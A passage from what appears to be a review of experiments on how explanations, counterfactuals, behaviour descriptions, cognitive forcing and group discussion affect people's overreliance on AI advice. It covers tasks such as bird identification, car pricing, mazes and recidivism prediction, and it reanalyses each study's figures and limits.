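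The images weaken the whole test of the four explanations. Each combination of case and explanation used one pair of images, which 15 people saw. In the case with the wrong rating, the causal story came with a wildfire, the comparison with a hurricane, and the other two explanations with floods. The evidence for an advantage of causal stories therefore comes from a single wildfire, where people may have found the error easier to spot. The evidence about marks and words is better because the same people saw both for the same image.

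### Wrong explanations with right advice

Those explanations came from people. When software produces them, a right answer can come with a wrong explanation, because separate procedures often generate the two. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of such mismatches. The researchers recruited 136 people, mainly from birding and conservation groups and from online workers with nature-related jobs. A test with six birds divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

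Each person named the species in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. For 67 people, the explanation was the three training photographs that the model's internal measurements placed closest to the new one. The other 69 read a generated description, which might mention a yellow belly, black stripes on the breast and a grey head. The AI was right about six photographs and wrong about six. In each set of six, three explanations fitted the AI's answer and three did not. A description did not fit if it contained a factual error about the species the AI had named, and a set of photographs did not fit if at least two of the three showed other species.

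When the photographs did not fit, non-experts who had first answered wrongly switched to the AI's correct answer 26 percentage points less often (p = 0.01). Experts switched 16 points less often, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

When the AI's advice was wrong, photographs that matched it misled the experts. They kept a correct first answer 57% of the time if the photographs did not match the AI's wrong answer, but only 29% of the time if all three showed the species it had named. The experts apparently took matching photographs as confirmation, and several participants wrote that such photographs made an answer more convincing.

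Written descriptions had much smaller effects. Incorrect descriptions lowered non-experts' acceptance of right advice by 3 points and experts' resistance to wrong advice by 9, but neither difference was significant. A description such as "brown wings and a yellow beak" fits so many birds that readers may not notice an error in it. These short sentences came from a purpose-built generator, so the result may not hold for the longer, more specific text that current models write.

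| Share of birds named correctly | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| Experts, descriptions | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |
| Non-experts, descriptions | 6.3% | 45.8% |

The figures for people alone are calculated from the gains that Morrison and colleagues report. Experts working with the AI did better than either the experts or the AI alone, a result called complementary performance that few experiments have found. But the AI scored 50% because the researchers chose the photographs to produce that score. The model was right on 86% of the 1,864 test photographs they chose from. In ordinary use, experts would have had fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake.

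Non-experts could name few birds without the AI, so they rarely had a correct answer to give up when its advice was wrong. This means the experiment shows little about how they resist wrong advice. It shows more about how explanations affected their use of the AI. They were right 49.3% of the time with photographs that fitted the AI's answer and 36.7% of the time with photographs that did not.

An explanation that does not fit the AI's answer can still be useful. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but the three photographs it found most similar all showed Tennessee warblers. The experimenters counted this explanation as wrong, though it showed the correct species. A mixture of species among the most similar photographs may also mean that the model cannot tell them apart, and in ordinary use such mixtures might well go together with errors. The researchers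 removed any such link by pairing fitting and unfitting explanations equally often with right and wrong advice. People who took a mixture as a warning may therefore have been using a reasonable rule that could not help them in this experiment.

The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations with words such as "definitely" and "might be". This made no significant difference to reliance, whereas sentences about certainty raised acceptance in Sun and colleagues' experiment with factual questions. When asked which tone they preferred, 31 of the 136 participants wanted it to depend on the AI's confidence in the answer.

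People struggle to tell similar bird species apart whichever explanation they see. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) reports a gain from showing people how a photograph corresponds to known ones, but the birds that confused people most were species that look nearly alike. When one classifier mistook a California gull for a western gull, 21 users failed to reject the answer, and 15 failed to reject the same mistake from a classifier that used a different kind of explanation. Similar photographs help least with such pairs, because a photograph of the wrong species also looks right.

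Wrong explanations can do harm even after people stop using the AI. *Don't Be Fooled*, a 2025 experiment with 160 people, tested how they affect reasoning and learning. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants who had worked with wrong written explanations while sorting buildings by architectural style did worse both with the AI and afterwards on their own. The experiment with birds found no measurable harm from wrong text.

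*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* also gives a reason to be cautious about using image tasks to test understanding. People's intuitions about what birds and buildings look like influence what they take from an explanation. A participant may do well after seeing a heat map because the photograph made the answer obvious, without having learned anything about how the model works.

### What would have changed the answer

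A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the system to give another answer. Supporters expect it to make people think about the case, whereas a heat map or a similar photograph mainly supports the answer already on the screen. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested this on videos of stroke patients raising a cup to the mouth. Seven therapists and ten lay people judged whether each patient reached the full range of movement and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning the trunk.

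The AI did not analyse the pixels directly. A depth camera had recorded the positions of the patients' joints, and a neural network classified measurements calculated from them. This made it possible to explain the results in terms that a therapist uses:

- The feature explanation named the three measurements that weighed most, such as the largest angle of the shoulder, and compared the patient's affected side with the unaffected side on a chart.
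- The counterfactual explanation gave new values for such measurements. In one example, the score would fall from full to limited range of movement if the shoulder value dropped to 0.65 and the elbow value to 0.19.

Every participant used both kinds of explanation. When the AI was right, both kinds improved performance and agreement between assessors. When it was wrong, both groups did worse with the AI than alone, but their performance dropped less with counterfactuals. The table shows how far each group's F1-score fell below its score without the AI.

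| Loss from wrong advice, in F1 points | Feature explanation | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Lay people | 18.0 | 14.0 |

Counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21% compared with the feature explanations. The therapists' performance fell less than the lay people's with either type of explanation, and the counterfactuals helped the therapists more, perhaps because a therapist knows whether a shoulder value of 0.65 is plausible. With 17 participants and few cases, the size of these differences is uncertain.

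Trust also fell, from 73.8 out of 100 with feature explanations to 45.2 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew regard the lower score as better calibrated because the AI was right in only three of the eight cases, or 37.5%. But a score of 45 on a trust questionnaire does not mean a person expects the AI to be right 45% of the time. The eight cases also made the model look worse than it did in tests on patients it had not seen in training, where it averaged an F1-score of 0.93 for range of movement and 0.79 for compensation. A user who kept the lower trust in daily work would undervalue the model.

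Other results on counterfactuals are mixed. Wang and Yin compared four kinds of explanation and found that counterfactuals did not help people calibrate their trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares counterfactuals that give a single value with ones that give a range. Only the ranges significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features of the case. Increased reliance differs from the benefit Lee and Chew found, which was that people followed wrong advice less often.

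Useful counterfactuals are harder to make for a system that works directly on pixels, because a therapist would learn nothing from "if 4,000 pixels were slightly darker." The designers would need an intermediate layer of quantities that people understand, such as joint angles or the named features in the sparrow experiment, and the explanation can be no better than the measurements in that layer.

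### Tracing a diagnosis to the slide

An intermediate layer can also lead the user back to the image. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath*, built a tool for grading meningiomas, a type of brain tumour. Four pathologists, averaging 21 years of experience, had told the researchers that they expect to trace an AI's diagnosis to plentiful evidence. Existing tools often searched for a single pattern, but the medical guidelines for grading combine several criteria from two laboratory tests.

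xPath gives its explanation in levels. The pathologist sees a suggested grade, with an arrow to the criterion that decided it. The criterion has a score, such as a count of dividing cells. From there the pathologist can open the list of findings behind the score, and then see each finding in its place on the slide. Neural networks detect the findings, but fixed rules from the guideline turn them into a grade, so a pathologist can follow that last step exactly.

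This comes close to source highlighting. A pathologist can confirm or reject the claim that a marked cell is dividing, whereas a heat map over a slide labelled "grade 3" leaves a doctor to guess what the system detected. The level of detail may matter to doctors in general, since Mishra and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians accepted an AI's separate findings in an image more readily than its overall conclusion. But like a list of extracted values, the list doesn't show what was missed, in this case the cells that the networks failed to detect.

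Twelve pathology professionals from three American medical centres, most of them senior residents, used xPath after less than an hour of learning it. They graded 17 of 20 cases (85%) correctly with xPath and 7 of 12 (58%) with an ordinary slide viewer. All 12 preferred xPath and said that it took less effort. With so few cases, chance could produce a difference in accuracy this large. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.12 if the cases are treated as independent.

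The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the traceable evidence, because the ordinary viewer had no AI at all. A version of xPath that gave only the suggested grade might have done as well. To measure what the evidence adds, an experimenter would have to give some pathologists the grade alone and include cases where the grade was wrong. Participants also saw the suggestion before they examined the evidence, and Gu and colleagues cite a finding by Fogliato and colleagues that radiologists agree with an AI more when its reading appears at the start.

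### Agreement between two judgements

Many judgements draw on both an image and other data, as when a radiologist reads a scan together with the patient's history, or a car buyer looks at photographs and mileage. Models that take in both usually give one answer, so the user cannot tell whether the image and the other data support the same conclusion. In 2026, Mishra and colleagues tested whether showing users this helps, using advice from GPT-5.1, a general-purpose multimodal model.

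The researchers took listings from a German car-sales website, and three independent experts decided whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. The researchers queried the model three times for each car, once with the price and up to four photographs, once with the price and the specifications, and once with all of this information. The answer to the last query served as the advice. Each participant saw 16 cars and had to look at every listing for at least 20 seconds. All participants had bought or assessed used cars before, but none was a professional dealer.

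The researchers divided the 240 participants into four groups of 60, all of which saw the overall advice. The first group saw nothing else. The second also saw the separate judgements based on the photographs and the specifications, the third also saw a short explanation of the overall advice, and the fourth also saw the separate judgements with an explanation for each. The advice was right for 75% of the cars.

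| What people saw | Final answers right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice alone | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% | 0.31 |
| With separate judgements | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.4% | 0.24 |
| With an explanation | 63.9% | 71.9% | 40.0% | 0.33 |
| With both | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% | 0.38 |

Mishra and colleagues call the first column appropriate reliance. It rises from row to row, but d′, calculated here from their figures, stays close to zero, which means people in every group could barely tell right advice from wrong.

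Nearly all of the improvement came from following the AI more often. People with only the overall advice followed it 64.9% of the time, and people with everything followed it 74.1% of the time. The AI was right 75% of the time, so following its advice 9.2 points more often, on cases picked at random, would add 4.6 points to accuracy. The actual gain was 5.1 points. All four groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the advice. When people overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to create an error as to correct one.

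Some of these differences are not firmly established. The researchers predicted gains and tested only for gains. The gain from explanations was significant (2.9 points, p = 0.025), though a two-sided test would put it at the edge of significance. The gain from separate judgements was not significant (2.2 points, p = 0.074), and the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. The clearest effects are on behaviour. Separate judgements made people follow right advice more often (p = 0.004) and override wrong advice less often (p = 0.040). Explanations also made people follow right advice more often (p = 0.007), with no measurable change in how often they overrode wrong advice.

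The effect of the separate judgements depended on whether they agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the photographs and the specifications led to the same judgement. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the advice was right.

| | Separate judgements hidden | Separate judgements shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements agree: right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
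| Judgements agree: wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Judgements disagree: right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Judgements disagree: wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Visible agreement persuaded people, so they caught fewer errors. Visible disagreement had no effect, although the researchers had expected it to act as a warning. Similarly, the birding experts gave up right answers when three photographs all showed the same wrong species.

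These judgements came from one model, which can make the same mistake about a car from its photographs and from its specifications, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Yousif and colleagues in which people treated sources that depended on one another as separate support, despite instructions to count only independent ones. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their own participants may have followed the apparent majority, but their data cannot establish this. Participants might also have taken agreement as a sign that the case was easy.

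The study's design may partly explain why participants did not seem to treat disagreement between the photographs and the specifications as a warning. The judgements based on photographs tended to favour "reasonable", so a conflict with the specifications may not have seemed alarming. The researchers had also barred the model from mentioning any conflict in its overall explanation, and each of the other explanations covered only its own source. Nobody told the participants why the two sources disagreed, and without feedback on their answers they could not learn how much weight to give a disagreement.

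In other settings, disagreement does have an effect, though not always a useful one. Lu and colleagues (2024) found that a second opinion contradicting the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found that people relied too much on a panel of AI advisers when it was unanimous and hesitated when it was widely split.

Showing disagreement could be worthwhile if it predicted errors, as it can in deployed systems. Mishra and colleagues propose displaying the separate judgements only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability. That would remove the misleading reassurance of seeing the judgements agree, unless users came to find the absence of a conflict notice just as reassuring.

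## Experiments on what makes people check AI advice

In most of the experiments on text and images, explanations made people follow an AI more often but hardly improved their ability to spot its mistakes. Three CSCW papers account for this differently. According to one, people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. According to another, people follow the AI out of habit and barely think about the explanation. According to the third, people do think about the explanation, but how they interpret it depends on what they already know about the task. These accounts lead to different remedies.

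### Weighing the effort of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats reliance as a choice between doing the task alone, checking the AI's answer, and simply accepting it. Accepting takes no effort but lets errors through, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. In many earlier experiments, explanations did not make checking much easier. If an AI estimates the calories in a meal and lists the ingredients as its explanation, adding up the ingredients takes about as much effort as judging the whole plate.

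To vary the effort involved, the researchers used mazes with four marked exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. In some conditions, a coloured line also showed the AI's route, which always passed through a wall when the AI was wrong. Participants practised with feedback, then worked without it, and the researchers measured how often they accepted a wrong exit. The five studies had 731 participants in all.

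1. **Harder mazes.** People solved small (10 × 10), medium (25 × 25) or large (50 × 50) mazes, with or without the line. The line reduced overreliance only in the large ones.
2. **Harder explanations.** Another 170 people read the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of seeing a line. They accepted more wrong exits than people with the line, and about as many as people with no explanation.
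3. **More obvious errors.** In large mazes, the line either stopped at the wall it had crossed or turned blue beyond it. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line accepted a wrong exit.
4. **Higher rewards.** In large mazes, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. They accepted fewer wrong exits when they could earn 50 cents.
5. **The price of an explanation.** 76 people chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and a smaller, changing sum for a maze with an explanation too. They gave up about 17 more credits for the line in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a line than for written directions.

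The size of these effects is easiest to see as odds, the chance of accepting a wrong exit divided by the chance of rejecting it. Vasconcelos and colleagues report differences estimated with a statistical model. The last column converts these differences, assuming they are on a log-odds scale.

| Comparison | Difference (95% interval) | Odds of accepting a wrong exit |
|---|---|---|
| Small mazes, no line against line | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 times higher without the line |
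| Medium mazes, no line against line | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 times higher without the line |
| Large mazes, no line against line | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 times higher without the line |
| Large mazes, directions against line | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 times higher with directions |
| Large mazes, 1 cent against 50 cents | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 times higher for 1 cent |

The results fit the account well, and the effect of the bonus is hard to explain if overreliance is only a habit. But the line was an unusually good explanation, because every wrong answer had a visible flaw and people need no special knowledge to see that a path cannot cross a wall. The blue line also marked the mistake, much as the red marks did in the experiment on chatbot citations.

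Before the mazes, the researchers had tested the same idea with questions about Wikipedia text, highlighting the answer in a passage of one paragraph or five. They saw no large effect and stopped both studies early. Many people without highlighting reported skimming the five paragraphs or searching them for key words, so highlighting would have saved them little work. These unfinished studies are weak evidence, but they suggest that highlighting sources will help someone checking a 2,000-word medical report more than someone checking a short abstract.

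### Forcing people to think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, start from the psychological distinction between fast, habitual thinking and slow, effortful thinking. They suspect that people rarely weigh each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations improves. Hospitals have used checklists and compulsory pauses to address a similar problem with doctors' hasty diagnoses. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgements as people make them.

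In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. It also suggested replacements and explained them by giving their estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour.

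Some participants saw all this at once, and some of them also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the advice, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. Another group had no AI. The table shows the share of meals for which people found the right ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the other two, using the fact that the advice was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

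| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals with right advice | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people without an AI. It brought no gain over all meals, because people also followed right advice less often. Part of the effect was therefore that people relied on the AI less overall, but they also got somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. People who saw the advice at once accepted 64% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 48% under forced thinking. Combined with the last row of the table, these rates give a d′ of about 0.22 without forcing and 0.49 with it, both of which are low. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and showing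 the AI's confidence made no significant difference either.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them again, but chance could explain both differences. The stronger evidence is a correlation in which people who trusted and liked a design less did better with it when the AI was wrong. But people who noticed the AI's mistakes could also have liked the design less as a result.

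Forced thinking also helped some people more than others. The researchers split participants by need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, people with high scores chose the best answer for both the ingredient to remove and its replacement in 11% of meals under forced thinking and 2% without it. For people with low scores, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, the two groups gained almost equally (21 and 17 percentage points). Only people with high scores trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

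This experiment cannot show whether people follow AI advice from habit or because they weigh the effort of checking it. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing can work by making it take more time or effort to accept the advice. For example, someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway saves no time by not thinking.

Forcing everyone to think about every case is slow and unpopular, so Buçinca and colleagues propose doing it only where it is likely to improve the decision. A system would then need some sign that a person is not checking. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in the mouse and keyboard records of 77 people who used a chatbot to take a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The chatbot's replies contained planted errors. People whose finished work contained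 few of these errors tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they pasted. Those with many errors skipped the initial reading, copied whole blocks of text and kept returning to the chatbot's replies.

Some of the people who relied too much on the chatbot hesitated and asked it a follow-up question, but then accepted its error anyway. A compulsory pause might not have helped them, because they already had doubts and raised them with the same chatbot that had made the mistake. The patterns are only correlated with overreliance, so a program that reacted to copying and pasting would also interrupt people who had good reason to copy.

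### What people already know about the task

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they used an AI's advice. The researchers define intuition as the beliefs and rules of thumb that people bring to a task from knowledge or experience. Half the participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then the same cases again with an AI that was right about ten of them.

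For eight of the cases, participants saw weighted features. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction for each and the true answer. They overrode the AI in three ways:

- They had a strong sense of the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers can earn good money and ignored the AI's prediction that a driver did not.
- They had a sense of which features matter, and found the AI's weighting of them wrong.
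- They noticed a sign that the AI was unreliable in that case, such as wrong predictions for both similar cases.

Adding up the results that Chen and colleagues report for the two tasks shows where the forms of explanation differed.

| Final answers right | Weighted features | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 114 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| When the AI was wrong | 16 of 78 | 34 of 78 |
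| Overall | 62.5% | 71.2% |

With weighted features, people did no better than the AI alone (62.5%) and hardly better than they had done without it (about 60%). They did better than both when they had similar cases instead, so the human-AI pair reached complementary performance. This advantage came entirely from decisions where the AI was wrong.

Most of that advantage came from the examples revealing the AI's record on similar cases. The AI had misjudged both similar cases in 23 of the 78 instances where its advice was wrong, and in none of the 130 where its advice was right. People who saw two such mistakes reached the right answer 20 times out of 23. In the other 55 instances of wrong advice, people shown examples reached it only 14 times, about as rarely as people who saw weighted features. Where the AI had been right about the similar cases, the examples offered no warning, much as matching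 photographs reassured the birding experts about a wrong species.

Weighted features also interfered with people's own judgement. One participant complained that the coloured words made them "think less", and another scanned the colours instead of reading the text. In the income task, participants with weighted features abandoned a correct first answer to follow wrong advice eight times. In five of these cases, they said they had only a weak sense of the answer and deferred to the AI.

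These participants explained their reasoning as they worked, so habit alone can't account for their mistakes. A person may study an explanation carefully and still not know enough to spot its errors. That limits how much making people think can help those who are new to a task.

Chen and colleagues regard their figures as exploratory. The group was small, most participants had experience with machine learning, and all had seen the same cases before. In an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, examples were less effective than weighted features at promoting appropriate reliance, although that experiment used a different kind of example.

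### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, they consider it much less important that the explanation be faithful to how the AI found its answer, because an unfaithful explanation can still prove that the answer is right.

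Fok and Weld classify 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation made the AI's answer verifiable, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 others, the explanation did not make the answer verifiable, and the pair did not outperform both the person and the AI alone. In the remaining three, the pair did so without a verifiable answer, but people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is neat, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, in a table that also records the outcomes, so the outcomes may have influenced their decisions.

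The gain from perfect verification is easy to calculate. Suppose an AI is right with probability *a* and a person working alone with probability *h*. If the person accepts every right answer, recognises every wrong one and then solves the case alone, the pair will be right with probability

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

Fok and Weld give the example of sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with it, and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%. Even an AI that is usually wrong can help if its mistakes are obvious. With the figures from the maze study, a person and an AI together could reach about 97%. The formula assumes that people do as well on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the rest, which may be too optimistic if the same cases are hard for both.

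How much an explanation can verify depends on the task, as a maze, a medical image and a loan decision show.

Finding the way out of a maze can take a long search, but checking a drawn path takes only as many steps as the path has. If the path is valid, the answer is right, but if the path goes through a wall, the exit may still be the right one. If a person instead has to say which of three exits has the shortest route, a path to one exit reveals nothing about the other two, so Fok and Weld expect it to be of little use, while the shortest paths to all three should help.

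An AI that reports lung cancer on a scan can highlight the region that most influenced its answer, but the highlight rarely settles the diagnosis. If it falls on a blemish outside the lung, the doctor knows that something has gone wrong. The AI may still be right about the cancer, though, so the doctor must read the scan from the beginning and saves no time. The AI can also highlight a suspicious-looking spot and be wrong about it, in which case the explanation looks convincing. Judging a highlight also takes some knowledge, such as where the prostate lies in an image. xPath, a tool for grading brain tumours, comes closer to verification because a pathologist can check each of its findings on the slide.

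Two people with identical details apply for loans, and the AI predicts that both will repay. One repays and the other defaults. Nothing in their applications could have revealed the difference, so no explanation could verify the prediction. An explanation might still expose a mistake in the data, such as an income with an extra zero.

The loan example also creates a problem for the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Under that definition, a loan officer who accepts the same advice in both cases relies appropriately in one and overrelies in the other, though the officer could not have told them apart. Fok and Weld call this definition outcome-graded and prefer a strategy-graded one, in which reliance is appropriate if the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. But a person who misjudges the AI's accuracy, or their own, can follow a strategy that seems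 sensible and still do badly.

The other experiments suggest that the claim about verification needs two amendments. Being able to verify an answer is not enough if people could have found it just as easily themselves, as in the Wikipedia task. An explanation can also help without verifying the answer. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the similar cases showed people when the AI was likely to be mistaken. Fok and Weld allow for this kind of knowledge about an AI's errors in their discussion of strategies. For example, if an AI almost never raises a false alarm, a person can accept its positive findings and examine only its negative ones.

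### Telling people where the system fails

The pathologists asked for similar knowledge before they used a new system. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether such knowledge helps. A behaviour description states how an AI performs on a particular type of case, for instance that it is 20% accurate or confuses two classes 80% of the time.

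The researchers recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, naming what a satellite image shows, and identifying birds. In each task, a third worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the AI's answers plus a description on the ten of their 30 cases where the AI was weak. Participants read that the AI was 90% accurate, but its answers were simulated and 73% of them were right. The AI was right on about 19 of the 20 ordinary cases and three of the ten where it was weak.

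| Task | Weak cases | Overall effect of AI with descriptions, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Very short reviews; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points more accurate |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points more accurate |

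In the bird task, people with descriptions did better than either people or the AI alone. But they did not score significantly higher overall in any task than people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. The clearest evidence for the descriptions comes from just two woodpecker species, which people could tell apart on their own. People did worse on these when they saw only the AI's answers, and recovered when they also read a warning in a description. A warning helps most when people can do the task but would otherwise defer to the AI.

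For fake reviews, the descriptions did not improve accuracy on the weak cases, probably because people can hardly recognise a fake review themselves. But when there are only two possible answers, an AI that is right 20% of the time is still informative, because the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A person who reversed the advice on all ten weak cases and accepted it on the rest would have been right on 26 of the 30 cases. The AI alone was right on 22, and participants scored lower than that. They had the information they needed but apparently did not see how to use it, which suggests that a description should include advice on how to act.

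Cabrera and colleagues also found signs that people relied more on the AI for cases without a warning. On the ordinary reviews, people with descriptions beat people without an AI by about 20 points, and people with only the AI's answer beat them by about 13, but the difference between the two AI groups was not significant. If this extra reliance is real, it is useful only while the descriptions cover most of the AI's weak spots, because people will also rely more on the AI in weak spots that have no warning. Ratings of trust, helpfulness and willingness to use the AI again did not change.

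Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tried to find an AI system's weak spots automatically so that developers could describe them. Their main model predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000 and was right 80% of the time. They then trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to predict where the main model would be wrong. The tree was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each branch groups similar people, so the display could show the AI's accuracy "for similar individuals" next to its overall accuracy.

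The 272 participants made 40 predictions each and learned after every one whether they had been right. The AI's advice was wrong in eight cases.

| What people saw | Average share right |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, with a notice that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

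Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. The best group averaged one more right answer in 40 than someone who accepted all the advice, who would have scored 80%. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them follow it more but barely improved their scores, as expected, since a single figure for the whole system can't help anyone decide when to follow it.

Of the eight wrong answers, four showed low figures for confidence and for accuracy for similar people, and four showed misleadingly high ones. Both displays made people less likely to accept the wrong answers with low figures, but more likely to accept those with high ones. Displaying uncertainty therefore helps only as far as it tracks the AI's real errors, and it does harm where the AI is wrong but the figures are high. Behzad and colleagues suggest that accuracy for similar people calibrates trust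 slightly better than confidence, but the difference between the two groups was not significant, and confidence led to slightly higher scores. Neither display changed how well people thought they understood the AI.

### Letting people correct the system

Schmidt and Bannon wanted users to be able to question and change a system as well as understand it. One way to allow this is to let users correct its output. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, examined how giving such feedback affects people's opinion of a system.

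In their first experiment, a simulated system drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some participants moved or resized the boxes when they were wrong, while others only marked whether the system was right. Those who adjusted the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. It made no significant difference whether participants believed the system was learning from their corrections, which it was not. All groups thought the system became less accurate over time, although its accuracy stayed the same.

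Two further experiments replaced the photographs with text. The system assigned a topic to a passage and listed the words that most strongly indicated it, and participants could edit the list. The amount of feedback had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy, and participants thought the system was improving when it was not. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected this contrast because a box is either in the right place or not, while the choice of the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. People who edit a word list may therefore feel that they are bringing the system closer to their own view rather than correcting a mistake, as they do when they move a box. Subjectivity may not be the whole reason, since the switch from images to text could also have affected the results.

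In both settings, people's opinion of the system drifted from its real accuracy, in opposite directions. For a tumour detector, where a correction is mostly a matter of fact, asking doctors to fix errors could make them trust the detector less than its accuracy warrants. Designers could counter this by showing the detector's measured accuracy next to the corrections, since doctors correcting its mistakes will remember those better than the slides it got right.

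## Experiments with groups and teams

In most experiments on AI advice, one person decides alone whether to follow it. Medical boards, juries and committees decide together, and a group may handle advice better or worse than its members would alone. One member may spot an error that the others missed, but members may also leave the checking to one another, or settle on whichever opinion came first, which is often the AI's.

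### Discussion and the AI's opinion

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared 93 individuals with 92 groups. Participants recruited online read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used. Groups started with three members, but 43 of them lost one. Each group discussed every case in a chat room until its members agreed. Nobody saw reasons for the program's predictions, but participants learned from eight practice cases, on which the program was right five times.

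| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 63% | 76% |
| Wrong advice followed | 53% | 68% |
| d′ | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Final decisions right | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the program significantly more often, whether it was right or wrong. The values of d′, calculated here from the averages, suggest that discussion did not help people tell right advice from wrong. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. It would have been small in any case, because the program was right on only about 57% of the cases the researchers had prepared, so following it more often could not change accuracy much.

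In the chat logs, many groups opened their discussion with the program's opinion, and some used it to break a tie. In one group, a member leaned towards "will reoffend" but was unsure, another disagreed, and a third proposed that they "just go with the machine". In another group, a member objected that the defendant's only earlier offence was a juvenile one, and the others agreed to override the program. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups defer when all members hold weak, conflicting opinions and override when one member holds a strong one. They did not test this, but groups that correctly rejected wrong advice were more confident in their decision than individuals who did the same.

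Members also discussed the program's record, and one pointed out that it had been wrong on many practice cases. Without reasons for individual predictions, members had little else to discuss about the program. People in groups understood which features drove its predictions no better than individuals did, and both understood this poorly.

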